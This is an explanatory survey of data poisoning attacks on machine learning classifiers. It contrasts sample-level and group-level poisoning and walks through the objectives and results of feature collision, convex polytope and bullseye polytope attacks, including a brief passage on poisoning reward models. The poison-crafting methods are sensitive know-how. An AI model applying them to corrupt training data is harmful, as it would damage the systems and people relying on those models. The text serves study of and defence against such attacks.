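# Group-level and sample-level data poisoning attacks on machine learning models

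## What sample-level and group-level poisoning mean

Data poisoning attacks a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model makes mistakes the attacker wants. In a sample-level attack, the attacker designs the poisoned examples to cause mistakes on one or a few known test inputs, called target instances, such as a particular photograph. A group-level attack raises errors or bias across a whole subpopulation, including members the attacker has never seen.

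In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers followed. The threat is practical because developers collect too much training data to check by hand. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on web pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker with a few Reddit accounts could easily add pages to such a collection. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes a cruder attack in which extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to corrupt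 Google's image search.

### Classifiers, features and boundaries

Most research on poisoning concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input x, such as an image or a row of census data, and returns a label y. Its developers train it on a set D of labelled examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a quantity that grows as the predictions depart from the labels. An ordinary training algorithm cannot distinguish wrong labels from right ones. If an attacker adds a set of poisons Dₚ to the data, the developers unknowingly minimise the loss over D and Dₚ together.

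The simplest kind is the linear classifier, which Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, write as h(x) = sgn(w·x + b). It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the sign of the total to choose the class. With weights (2, 1) and b = −4, the input (1, 1) scores −1 and is classified as negative, while (2, 1) scores +1 and is classified as positive. The score is zero along the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 4, which is the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs of different classes. Training sets w and b, so anyone who can influence the training data can tilt or shift the line to some extent.

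The earlier layers of a neural network, called the feature extractor, turn the raw input into a list of numbers, and a final layer classifies the list. The space of all such lists is the feature space. Two pictures of the same person in different light may differ at nearly every pixel and still be close together in feature space. The final layer is usually linear, so the decision boundary is flat in feature space, even if it is crooked in pixel space.

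Few developers train a large network from scratch. In transfer learning, they take a network already trained on a large dataset and retrain all or part of it for their own task. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish "last-layer" transfer learning, which keeps the feature extractor fixed, from "fine-tuning", which lets every layer change. In their face experiments with the image network VGG-16, last-layer transfer learning trains about 8,000 parameters and fine-tuning trains about 134 million. Cinà and colleagues use "fine-tuning" for the case in which only the classifier on top changes, so the term can mean retraining the whole network or only a small part of it. An attacker can compute exactly where a poison will land in feature space if the feature extractor is public and stays fixed, but can only estimate this if the whole network is retrained, because the feature space changes during training.

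### What attackers want

The survey by Cinà and colleagues sorts poisoning attacks into three categories. An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, is meant to make the model wrong as often as possible on ordinary inputs. A targeted attack causes errors on a specific set of test inputs and leaves the model otherwise sound. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training examples and labels them with a chosen class. The trained model then tends to assign that class to any input that contains the trigger.

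According to NIST, developers can usually detect indiscriminate attacks by monitoring standard performance figures. Cinà and colleagues consider these attacks unworkable where a customer pays an outsider to train a model and then checks its accuracy. Targeted attacks escape such checks because one wrong answer barely changes average accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues consider targeted attacks limited because the attacker must know the exact target points at training time and the effect is very local. They proposed the subpopulation attack as a middle ground, in which the attacker wants errors on one slice of the data, such as people of a certain age and sex, and normal behaviour everywhere else.

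Later taxonomies classify subpopulation attacks inconsistently. NIST lists them under targeted poisoning, which it defines by a small number of targeted samples, but then states that the attack generalises to every sample in the subpopulation. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also lists them among targeted attacks. Taxonomies disagree about backdoors too. Cinà and colleagues and NIST put them in a separate category, whereas *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats them as a specialised subset of targeted poisoning. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) divides all poisoning attacks into indiscriminate and targeted, and gives backdoors as its example of targeted attacks. The target of a "targeted" attack can therefore be one photograph, every input with a sticker on it, or every member of an ethnic group, so the term is of limited use for judging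 how much harm an attack can do.

### The distinction as Zeng and colleagues draw it

The terms "sample-level" and "group-level" come from *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition* (2023), in which Zeng, Yue and colleagues study classifiers that judge attributes such as age or smiling from a photograph of a face. They use the terms to distinguish their own attack on demographic groups from earlier work. They describe traditional targeted poisoning as starting from access to the target instance. The attacker crafts poisons around it, and after training "the decision boundary near the targeted test sample is locally distorted", which causes the wrong prediction. In their own attack, the attacker sees no test data. The poisons deform the boundary statistically for the group as a whole, and the damage extends to members of the group who appear later.

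This contrast combines two questions, whether the attacker needs the test inputs while crafting the poisons and how many inputs the trained model gets wrong as a result. An attack that doesn't need the test inputs is test-data-free. Cinà and colleagues treat the two questions separately. They use "attack specificity" to describe which samples the attack affects, and they list whether the attacker has the test samples under the attacker's knowledge. They remark that earlier work had not made the assumption of access to test samples explicit, although some attacks depend on it.

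The two answers tend to go together. Cinà and colleagues note that an attack fitted to particular test instances should not be expected to work on other samples, even of the same class. Zeng and colleagues, however, cite exceptions in both directions. A 2020 fairness attack by Mehrabi and colleagues uses test data to craft its poisons but aims to create bias between groups. "Unlearnable" training examples, which spoil a dataset for anyone who trains on it, need no test data and single out no group. So it seems safer to treat "sample-level" and "group-level" as names for two common combinations of answers than as a complete division of the field.

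A linear final layer can only tilt or shift its whole decision boundary, not bend it around one point. In last-layer transfer learning, a sample-level attack therefore has a local effect if few other inputs lie in the region the boundary moves across, which depends on the data as much as on the attacker.

Zeng and colleagues also call their attack clean-label, which is independent of both questions. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example keeps the label a human would give it, and the attacker changes only the content, usually by too little for the eye to notice. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the label. NIST describes inserting several mislabeled samples as an effective targeted attack in itself, and says this is why researchers mostly study targeted poisoning in the clean-label setting. Clean-label attacks also match how some real systems get their data. Anyone can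 submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but the label, malware or benign, comes from antivirus signatures or other outside methods.

### Measuring the spread

Jagielski and colleagues specify which inputs an attack targets with a filter function F, chosen by the attacker. F returns 1 for inputs in the target subpopulation and 0 for all others. They define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close together under some distance measure. That measure can be based on shared attributes (distance 0 within the group, 1 outside it) or on distance in a network's feature space.

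Write A(D) for the model that the training algorithm A produces from clean data D, and A(D ∪ Dₚ) for the model it produces once the poisons are in. Two quantities then describe the result:

Target damage = Pr[A(D ∪ Dₚ)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1] − Pr[A(D)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1]

Collateral damage = Pr[A(D ∪ Dₚ)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0] − Pr[A(D)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0]

Target damage is the error rate inside the subpopulation after poisoning minus the rate before it, and collateral damage is the same difference outside the subpopulation. Suppose a clean model errs on 10 per cent of a subpopulation and a poisoned one on 45 per cent, while the error rate elsewhere rises from 12.0 to 12.2 per cent. Target damage is then 0.35 and collateral damage is 0.002. If the subpopulation makes up 1 per cent of all inputs, the overall error rate rises by only about half a percentage point, and a developer who watches only that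 figure would probably attribute the rise to chance.

The filter F puts three of the four goals on one scale, according to how many inputs it selects. If F selects a single input that the clean model gets right, the attack is targeted. Target damage is then 1 if the poisoned model gets that input wrong and 0 if it does not, and damage on any other input is collateral. If F selects every input, the attack is indiscriminate. Target damage is then the rise in the overall error rate, and there are no other inputs on which collateral damage could occur. Subpopulation attacks fall between these two. Backdoor attacks do not fit on this scale, because F sorts inputs as they naturally occur and a backdoor works on inputs to which someone has added a trigger. For backdoors, Jagielski and colleagues define the target distribution as the natural data with the trigger applied, and the distribution to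 protect as the natural data without it.

The choice of inputs for estimating target damage matters a great deal. Jagielski and colleagues use a test set that the attacker has not seen. They contrast this with earlier work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who attacked an image classifier so that it would misclassify a hand-picked set of green cars and did not check other green cars. Success on those pictures does not show whether the attack affected green cars in general or only those photographs. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that, because they describe subpopulations as subsets of the input space, one could technically view their own experiments as targeted attacks on a set of points. They still prefer the subpopulation framework because the attack does not aim at particular points within the set.

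A group-level attack can succeed without making the model misclassify every member of the group. Rose and colleagues count an attack as successful if the poisoned model misclassifies at least half of the subpopulation. They had earlier required it to misclassify the whole subpopulation, but found that a few outliers often determined how difficult the attack was.

### A small worked contrast

Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Its training set is ten points on a line, at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, all labelled "benign". An attacker knows that an input at 4.3 will arrive and wants it misclassified, so they add one training point at 4.35 labelled "malicious". That point is now the closest to 4.3, so the classifier labels the input malicious. It does the same to any input between 4.175 and 4.675, the midpoints between the poisoned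 point and its neighbours at 4 and 5. Inputs elsewhere on the line, such as one at 8.6, are still labelled benign. The attacker needed only one poisoned point, but had to know about the input at 4.3 in advance.

Some learners sort inputs into groups and give every member of a group the label that most of its training examples carry. Jagielski and colleagues analyse learners of this type in an appendix. Suppose one group has 100 training examples, all labelled benign. Adding one example labelled malicious does not change the group's label, however close to a target the attacker puts it. Adding 100 ties the vote, and adding 101 makes the learner label the entire group malicious, including people or files that did not exist when the attacker prepared the data. The attacker needs to know how to produce examples that belong to the group, but does not need to know anything about a particular test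 input.

In these two cases, how far the damage spreads depends on the learner as well as the attacker's plan. In the nearest-neighbour case, the attacker would have to scatter poisoned points all along a stretch of the line to flip its labels. No sample-level attack exists against the majority learner, because all members of a group change label together. Real networks lie between these extremes.

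The second case also shows why a poisoning rate means little without its base. The 101 poisons equal 101 per cent of the group, but only about 1 per cent of a clean training set of 10,000 examples. Jagielski and colleagues state their rates relative to the subpopulation, so a rate of 2 means two poisons per member, whereas the 5 per cent in Zeng and colleagues' main experiments is a share of the training data.

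### Measuring bias between groups

Some attackers want a model to treat two groups differently. Error rates within one group do not capture this difference, so researchers mostly use two other measures, both for classifiers that give a positive or negative answer.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups in the rate of positive predictions. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes exact parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice: if employers select 50 per cent of applicants from the most successful racial, ethnic or sex group, they must select at least 40 per cent from every other. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), takes the true answers into account. It requires equal true positive rates (the share of real positives that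 the classifier accepts) and equal false positive rates (the share of real negatives that it accepts). Suppose that a lender's classifier judges 100 applicants from each of two groups, and that half of each group would in fact repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted among those who would repay | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Accepted among those who would not | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Accepted overall | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

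The demographic parity gap is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The true positive rates differ by 0.30 and the false positive rates by 0.10. Combining these two differences into a single equalized odds gap could give 0.40 (the sum), 0.30 (the larger) or 0.20 (the average). Papers use different methods, and not all of them state which. Zeng and colleagues must be adding the differences, because they report a value of 1.0160, and neither the larger difference nor the average can exceed 1.

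In the lending example, the sum is exactly twice the demographic parity gap. This always happens when half of each group is truly positive and both rate gaps favour the same group. Most of the values that Zeng and colleagues report have the same ratio, so their two fairness measures are nearly the same measure on different scales.

The measures can also disagree. If 60 of the 100 applicants in group A would repay and 30 of the 100 in group B would, a perfect classifier has an equalized odds gap of zero and a demographic parity gap of 0.30. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* counts this as a flaw of demographic parity, which rules out perfect classifiers whenever the true outcome is correlated with group membership.

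A wider gap does not always mean target damage. If an attacker starts from the table's original figures and makes the classifier accept 20 more people in group A who would not repay, the demographic parity gap doubles to 0.40, but nothing changes for group B, so target damage on that group is zero. An attack on fairness may hurt one group or favour the other, and the gap alone does not show which. The gap is also a poor guide to overall accuracy. *Adversarial Bias* (2025), an attack judged on both gaps, aims to widen them while affecting total accuracy as little as possible.

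### Five questions to ask of an attack

1. Must the attacker hold the target instance while crafting the poisons?
2. Must someone alter the test input for the attack to work? Backdoors need a trigger at test time. Targeted and subpopulation attacks work on inputs that nobody has touched.
3. Does the effect reach inputs that the attacker has not seen? Only a test on held-out members of the group can answer this.
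4. Does the attacker change labels, or is the attack clean-label?
5. What must the attacker know of the model? In the white-box setting the attacker knows everything about the system under attack. A common weaker assumption is that the attacker trains a surrogate model on similar data, crafts the poisons against that, and hopes that they also work on the victim's.

Backdoor attacks are hard to classify as sample-level or group-level because they need an altered test input but can work on images the attacker has never seen. Zeng and colleagues class them as sample-level. Group-level attacks that use no test data also differ in how much the attacker needs to know about the model. Zeng and colleagues' own attack, which keeps every label clean, requires far more of this knowledge than Jagielski and colleagues' attack. Zeng and colleagues' attacker knows the classifier's architecture, its parameters,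 and the learning rate and batch size used in training. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker has neither the victim's parameters nor its actual training data, and instead uses a separate dataset from the same distribution and, in most of the experiments, knowledge of the architecture.

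## Feature collision against one chosen image

An attacker who controls the labels can make a classifier misjudge one known photograph by adding it to the training data with the wrong label, though anyone who checks the data may notice a fish labelled "dog". In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) got a similar effect from an image that an honest labeller would call a dog. The image resembles the fish only in feature space, and they call the technique feature collision. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) still described it as the dominant approach to clean-label poisoning in *MetaPoison*.

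The attack suits someone who cannot alter the test input. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but can get poisoned examples into the filter's training data by emailing people inside the organisation that uses it.

### Target, base and poison

The attack involves three images. The target, t, is the test image the attacker wants misclassified, say a photograph of a fish. The base, b, is an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants the model to choose instead, say a dog. The poison, p, is a copy of the base with small changes to its pixels. A labeller sees a dog and labels the poison "dog", and the developers train the model on it. The attack succeeds if the trained model calls the fish a dog. In tasks with more than two classes, Shafahi and colleagues count any other wrong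 answer as a failure.

To make the poison, the attacker looks for the image x that minimises a sum of two terms:

p = argminₓ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f is the feature extractor, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The feature term, ‖f(x) − f(t)‖², is small when the poison x is close to the fish t in feature space. The pixel term, ‖x − b‖², is small when x still looks like the dog b. β sets the weight of the pixel term. If β is too high, the poison remains a dog in feature space and has no effect on the target, but if β is too low, the poison may look strange enough for a labeller to reject it.

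The attacker starts from the base image and alternates between two steps. The forward step moves each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the feature term: x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖², where λ is the step size. The backward step pulls the result part of the way back to the base by taking the weighted average (x̂ + λβb)/(1 + λβ). Shafahi and colleagues repeated both steps up to 1,000 times in one experiment and 12,000 times in another.

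A case without any network shows what the two terms do. Suppose an image is a single number and f leaves it unchanged, with b = 0, t = 10 and β = 0.25. The objective is then (x − 10)² + 0.25x². Its slope, 2(x − 10) + 0.5x, is zero at x = 8, where the total is 4 + 16 = 20. Staying at the base would cost 100, and going all the way to the target would cost 25. With a step size of 0.1, the forward step goes from 0 to 2 and the backward step returns to about 1.9. The next round ends near 3.4, and later rounds creep up to 8. (These figures use 2λβ in the backward step. The formula that Shafahi and colleagues print, with λβ, halves the pixel penalty and would settle at 8.89. This hardly matters in practice, since the attacker adjusts β until the poison looks right.)

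A poison at 8 would be useless because it is 2 away from the target fish and 8 away from the base dog, so a labeller would see something closer to the fish. If the features are the pixels, no image can be close to the target in features and close to the base in pixels.

### Near the dog in pixels, near the fish in features

A real feature extractor combines many pixels into each feature, so the attacker can change a feature a lot by changing many pixels slightly. In a toy example, each image has 10,000 pixels and the feature f is the sum of their values. The base is all zeros, so its feature is 0. The target has 100 pixels at 1, 90 at −1 and the rest at 0, so its feature is 10. Raising every pixel of the base by 0.001 produces an image whose feature is also 10. Its squared pixel distance from the base is only 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01, whereas the target's is 190. With β still at 0.25, the best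 poison has a feature of 9.99975 and is almost identical to the base.

The toy has one feature and an exact solution. InceptionV3, the image network in Shafahi and colleagues' first experiment, computes 2,048 features through many non-linear layers. The attacker therefore has to search for a poison step by step and cannot be sure in advance of finding a good one. There was already evidence that such images exist. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that imperceptible changes to one natural image can make its internal representation mimic that of another. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives their objective as minimising the feature distance to a "guide" image while changing no pixel by more than a fixed amount. This is nearly the feature-collision objective, with a hard limit on each pixel in place of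 the pixel term. Shafahi and colleagues also ran their one-poison attack with such a limit, of 2 on a scale with a range of 255, and it worked just as well. Their new step was to put the altered image into the training data with its correct label.

### How the poison moves the boundary

Before retraining, the model would classify the poison as a fish, because it lies among the fish in feature space. Its label is "dog", so the loss on it is high. If only the final layer can change, training reduces this loss by moving the decision boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The target has almost the same features as the poison, so it ends up on the dog side too. Training does not correct this error because the target is not in the training data, so misclassifying it does not raise the loss.

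Suppose there are only two features, x₁ and x₂, and the clean model classifies an image as a fish whenever x₁ is positive. The target is a fish at (1, 3), and the attacker adds a poison labelled "dog" at (1, 2.9). Retraining could change the score from x₁ to x₁ − 0.42x₂, which rotates the boundary by about 23 degrees. The poison now scores −0.22 and the target −0.26, so the model classifies both as dogs. It still correctly classifies an ordinary fish at (2, 0.5), which scores 1.79, and an ordinary dog at (−2, 0.5).

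Any fish in the wedge between the old boundary and the new one, such as one at (0.5, 2), also changes sides. In their first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues measured an average rotation of 23 degrees. A rotation that large would sweep across much of a two-dimensional plot, but very few of their test images changed sides. With 2,048 features, the boundary can turn in many more directions, including some along which ordinary images hardly vary.

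Shafahi and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, a defence in which developers train a model on deliberately misleading images with their correct labels. A poison is also a misleading image with a correct label, and training on it makes the model better at recognising disguised dogs, with the side effect that the model misclassifies the fish.

### One poison and a frozen feature extractor

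In the transfer-learning experiment, Shafahi and colleagues froze every layer of InceptionV3 except the last and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish. The training set held 900 images of each class from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test set held 1,099 images, 698 of dogs and 401 of fish. They attacked every test image, each time adding one poison image to the 1,800 clean images and retraining the final layer from random weights. They stopped adjusting a poison image after 1,000 iterations or once it came within 3 units of the target in feature space. The smallest distance between any two training images was also 3 units.

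All 1,099 attacks succeeded. The poisoned models gave the wrong answer with a median confidence of 99.6 per cent. Test accuracy, originally 99.5 per cent, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 in the worst case. On a test set of this size, 0.2 points is about two images, and the target would normally be one of them. A clean model already gets five or six of the images wrong, so a few of the 1,099 successes probably needed no attack.

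Koh and Liang had attacked the same network on the same task a year earlier, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Their method estimates how a change to one training image would affect the model's prediction on a given test image. By altering one of the 1,800 training images, they flipped the prediction on 335 of 591 test images, or 57 per cent. Altering two images flipped 77 per cent, and altering ten flipped all but one. Shafahi and colleagues cite the 57 per cent for comparison, but the attacks are not quite comparable because Koh and Liang altered an existing training image and Shafahi and colleagues added a new one.

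The small size of the task also contributed to the perfect score. The final layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples. With more weights than examples, training can fit every example exactly, including a poison that lies among images of the other class. Shafahi and colleagues give this as the reason for their 100 per cent success rate, which they say is not generally possible in transfer learning. They repeated the experiment with cats as a third class, using 2,700 clean images but also more weights. All 100 attacks they tried succeeded, and accuracy on clean images was 96.4 per cent. They did not test a case with many more examples than weights, where an isolated poison might remain misclassified.

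### Fifty poisons when every layer can change

In the end-to-end experiment, Shafahi and colleagues trained all layers of the network. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and a scaled-down version of the image network AlexNet that classified 74.5 per cent of test images correctly. They started from weights already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained for another ten epochs, or passes through the data, with the poisons included.

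A single poison failed when the feature extractor was retrained too. In one example, the target was an airplane and the poison was a frog, and the two overlapped in feature space before retraining. Afterwards, the poison was back among the frogs, the target was still among the airplanes, and the final boundary had barely moved. This happened because the poison exploits a flaw in the earlier layers, which give a picture of a frog the features of an airplane. Training those layers on that picture with the label "frog" corrects the flaw. When the extractor is frozen, training can only move the boundary.

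To stop training from separating the poison from the target, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it. This step, which they call watermarking, replaces the base b with γt + (1 − γ)b, where t is the target and γ is the opacity of the overlay. At 30 per cent opacity, a pixel with value 200 in the base frog and 100 in the target airplane becomes 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 200 = 170. The network cannot easily learn to ignore the traces of the airplane in the poison while still recognising the airplane. They also made about 50 poisons from 50 different bases, so that the network would have to separate all of them from the target at once.

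With 50 poisoned images, 0.1 per cent of the training set, about 60 per cent of attacks made a model classify a bird as a dog. This figure is based on 30 trials and has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Attacks intended to make a model classify randomly chosen airplanes as frogs succeeded 53 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 70 per cent for the 50 airplanes that the clean model classified correctly but with the least confidence. An attacker who can choose among several targets therefore does better with an unusual one. Shafahi and colleagues say their attacks do not degrade performance on other inputs, but they give no overall accuracy figure for the end-to-end runs.

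They also removed one part of the method at a time while attacking a single airplane image. The attack failed without the overlay, without the optimisation, and when all 50 poisons came from the same base. This suggests that the overlay, the optimisation and varied bases are all necessary, though one target is weak evidence. Huang and colleagues later called the overlay critical to the original success. In their comparison under the same fine-tuning conditions, feature collision failed without it.

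Even when the end-to-end attack worked, the final boundary rotated by only a fraction of a degree. The earlier layers changed instead and moved the target across the boundary into the frog region. Zeng and colleagues describe sample-level attacks as distorting the boundary near the target. This description fits both experiments in pixel space, where the target ends up on the wrong side of the boundary while most other images stay on the same side as before. It fits less well in feature space, because the transfer-learning attack rotates the entire flat boundary, while the end-to-end attack moves the target and leaves the boundary almost unchanged.

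The overlay makes it less clear that the attack is clean-label. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 30 per cent overlay is often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10 images, but a 50 per cent overlay is noticeable. They concede that the poisoned frog images made to attack airplane images do not always look clean. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) shows a cat image that the attack made unrecognisable. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) goes further and groups overlays with label flipping as schemes that are easy to detect by checking the data, unlike clean-label attacks.

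### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the exact target image, because f(t) appears in the objective. They also need the feature extractor with its parameters, since they must compute f and its gradient thousands of times. Finally, they need a way to get the poison into the training set. The University of Maryland's project page, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), lists three: leaving an image on the web for a scraper to collect, working as an insider, and submitting data to a system that accepts it from unverified users. The attacker does not need the victim's training data, control over labels, or access to the model at test time.

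The assumption that the attacker knows the extractor is fairly reasonable. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, calls the threat quite realistic because most transfer learning starts from a few standard public models. An attacker who guesses which of these a company has used can download the same one. But Huang and colleagues point out that the datasets developers use for fine-tuning tend to be small and carefully chosen, which makes them hard to poison. Large datasets scraped from the web are easier to poison, but developers use them to train networks from scratch, so the attacker has no fixed extractor to copy.

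In some of the proposed uses, the attacker is less likely to have the exact image. The project page gives the example of an employee who submits a poisoned photo ID and gains "back-door control" of a company's face recognition system. The camera at the door will take a new photograph each time, in different light and from a different angle. The attacker could make a poison from an old photograph, but would have to hope that the new one is close to the old one in feature space. The attack makes more sense for a file that will arrive unchanged, such as a particular piece of malware.

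### How the results held up

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the most thorough later test of these claims. They recreated the end-to-end attack with 50 poisons and a 30 per cent overlay, choosing targets and classes at random. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time and ran 100 trials of each version.

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original set-up, small AlexNet | 92% |
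| Training images normalised and randomly cropped or flipped | 42% or 51%, depending on the training algorithm |
| Extractor trained on a separate dataset | 16% |
| No pixel changed by more than 8 out of 255 | 7% |
| Target image flipped left to right at test time | 7% |
| ResNet-18, a more widely used network, as the victim | 4% |
| Poisons made on AlexNet, victim a ResNet-18 | 4% |

The recreated attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 53 to 60 per cent for the original, so the low figures further down cannot be due to a poor recreation. Most of the changes are ordinary practice, since developers routinely crop and flip training images and few would choose a small AlexNet. The separate dataset matters because Shafahi and colleagues had used CIFAR-10 both to train the network initially and to retrain it, which is not transfer learning in the usual sense.

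The attack failed on flipped targets 93 per cent of the time, even though a mirror image shows the same object in the same light. This is a problem for the employee with the photo ID, and it is also the clearest evidence that the damage is mostly limited to the exact target image.

The closest later counterpart to the dog-and-fish experiment is Schwarzschild and colleagues' transfer-learning benchmark, in which the extractor is frozen. On CIFAR-10, with 25 poisons among 2,500 training images and the same limit of 8 on pixel changes, feature collision succeeded 22 per cent of the time when the attacker knew the extractor exactly and 7 per cent when the victim used a different one. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, the two figures were 49 and 2 per cent. Using 250 poisons raised the CIFAR-10 rate to 93 per cent when the attacker knew the extractor, but the benchmark has only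 250 images per class, so this amounts to poisoning the entire base class. By comparison, when Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, no single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results for any class, and for frogs the largest source supplied 5. These tests suggest that the perfect score on dogs and fish depended heavily on the task, though they do not refute it.

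Feature collision did worst against networks trained from scratch. Huang and colleagues never succeeded in getting birds classified as dogs, however many poisons they used, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found a success rate of 1.3 per cent with 500 poisons. Geiping and colleagues put the feature-collision objective into their own, more robust attack procedure and poisoned 1 per cent of CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 52.5 per cent of the time on a six-layer network, with pixel changes of up to 32 out of 255. On ResNet-18, with changes of up to 16, it succeeded 1.25 per cent of the time, or on one model out of 80. Feature collision can therefore work against a network trained from scratch when a shallow network and large pixel changes favour the attacker.

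These weaknesses prompted other attacks on single images, including the convex polytope attack in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) and gradient matching in *Witches' Brew*. The collision can also make a poison detectable. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) filters training images by comparing each image's label with those of its neighbours in feature space.

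Researchers still use feature collision, mostly in settings that suit it. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned data, includes it among its test attacks and assumes that the attacker knows the pre-trained extractor. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applies it to reward models, which learn from human preferences to score the output of image generators. The attacker alters an image to lie close to a chosen target image in the reward model's feature space, then pairs it with a worse image. In a blind study of 120 such pairs, human annotators preferred the altered image 92 per cent of the time, so the attacker got the intended label without controlling the annotators.

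## Stronger attacks on one chosen image

A feature-collision poison works because it has nearly the same features as the target, but those features come from one particular network. Another network, even one with the same architecture but different weights, may place the two images far enough apart that the retrained boundary can pass between them. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's feature extractor has to rely on surrogate models.

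Using more surrogates helps only up to a point. To collide with the target, a poison has to match it in hundreds or thousands of features, and each extra surrogate adds a similar number. Zhu, Huang and colleagues found in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that a poison optimized to match this many features tends to contain visible traces of the target. When they made pictures of hooks collide with a picture of a fish, a fish's tail showed up in one hook picture and almost a whole fish in another. They proposed the convex polytope attack, which constrains each poison less.

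### Surrounding the target

In this attack, several poisons surround the target in feature space and none of them has to be close to it. The target's features f(t) must be a weighted average of the features of the k poisons:

f(t) = c₁f(p₁) + … + cₖf(pₖ), where every weight is at least 0 and the weights add up to 1

The convex polytope is the set of all such averages. For two poisons it is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle.

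If a linear classifier labels every poison "dog", it must label any target inside the polytope "dog" too. The proof takes two lines:

1. For any other class, the dog score minus that class's score is a linear function of the features plus a constant, and it is positive at every poison.
2. Its value at the target is the weighted average of its values at the poisons, so it is positive there as well.

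Suppose two poisons lie at (1, 1) and (1, 5) and the target lies at (1, 3). No straight boundary can put both poisons on the dog side and the target on the fish side, even though each poison is 2 units from the target. A single poison at (1, 2.5) would be four times closer, but a boundary at x₂ = 2.75 would separate it from the target. Conversely, if the target is outside the polytope, some linear classifier labels all the poisons "dog" and the target "fish".

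The guarantee requires two conditions that the attacker cannot check. The target must lie inside the polytope in the victim's feature space, and the victim's classifier must give every poison its training label. To make the first more likely, the attacker minimises the gap between f(t) and the weighted average, summed over many surrogates, while limiting how much each pixel changes. The weights can differ between surrogates. The attacker also uses dropout, which switches off random units in the surrogates at each step, to imitate a larger collection of networks.

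Zhu and colleagues tested the convex polytope attack on CIFAR-10. The victim took a network trained on 48,000 images, froze its feature extractor and retrained the final layer on 500 other images. Five of the 500 were poisoned pictures of ships, meant to make the model classify one photograph of a frog as a ship. The attacker had 18 surrogates from six architectures, trained on the same 48,000 images. Six of the eight victim networks shared an architecture with the surrogates but not their weights, and the other two had architectures new to the attacker. Over 50 target frogs, feature collision succeeded no more than half the time against any victim, while the convex polytope attack succeeded nearly half the time or more against most of them.

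The attack almost always failed when the victim retrained every layer. Zhu and colleagues then built a polytope at several depths of the network, which raised the success rate above 60 per cent against all four architectures represented among the surrogates in that experiment. GoogLeNet, which is less similar to the surrogates, remained hard to poison.

### Centring the target

The convex polytope attack has no reason to improve a set of poisons once the target is inside the polytope, so the target tends to end up just within an edge. A slight difference between the surrogate and the victim can then put it outside. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fixed every weight at 1/k, so that the attacker minimises

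‖f(t) − (1/k)(f(p₁) + … + f(pₖ))‖²

This reaches zero only when the target is at the poisons' centre. To check that centring caused the improvement, they also tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. Sets with more nearly equal weights generally did better, especially against unfamiliar architectures.

Fixing the weights improved speed most. It cut the time for one target from 1,002 minutes to 47, because computing the weights takes up most of the convex polytope attack's running time. With a frozen extractor and a shorter run, success rose only from 37 to 43 per cent. When the victim retrained every layer, success rose by about 18 percentage points, or 27 with extra averaging over dropout. These figures apply when the surrogates learned from the same images as the victim's extractor. When the two training sets had no images in common, both attacks succeeded only 20 to 25 per cent of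 the time.

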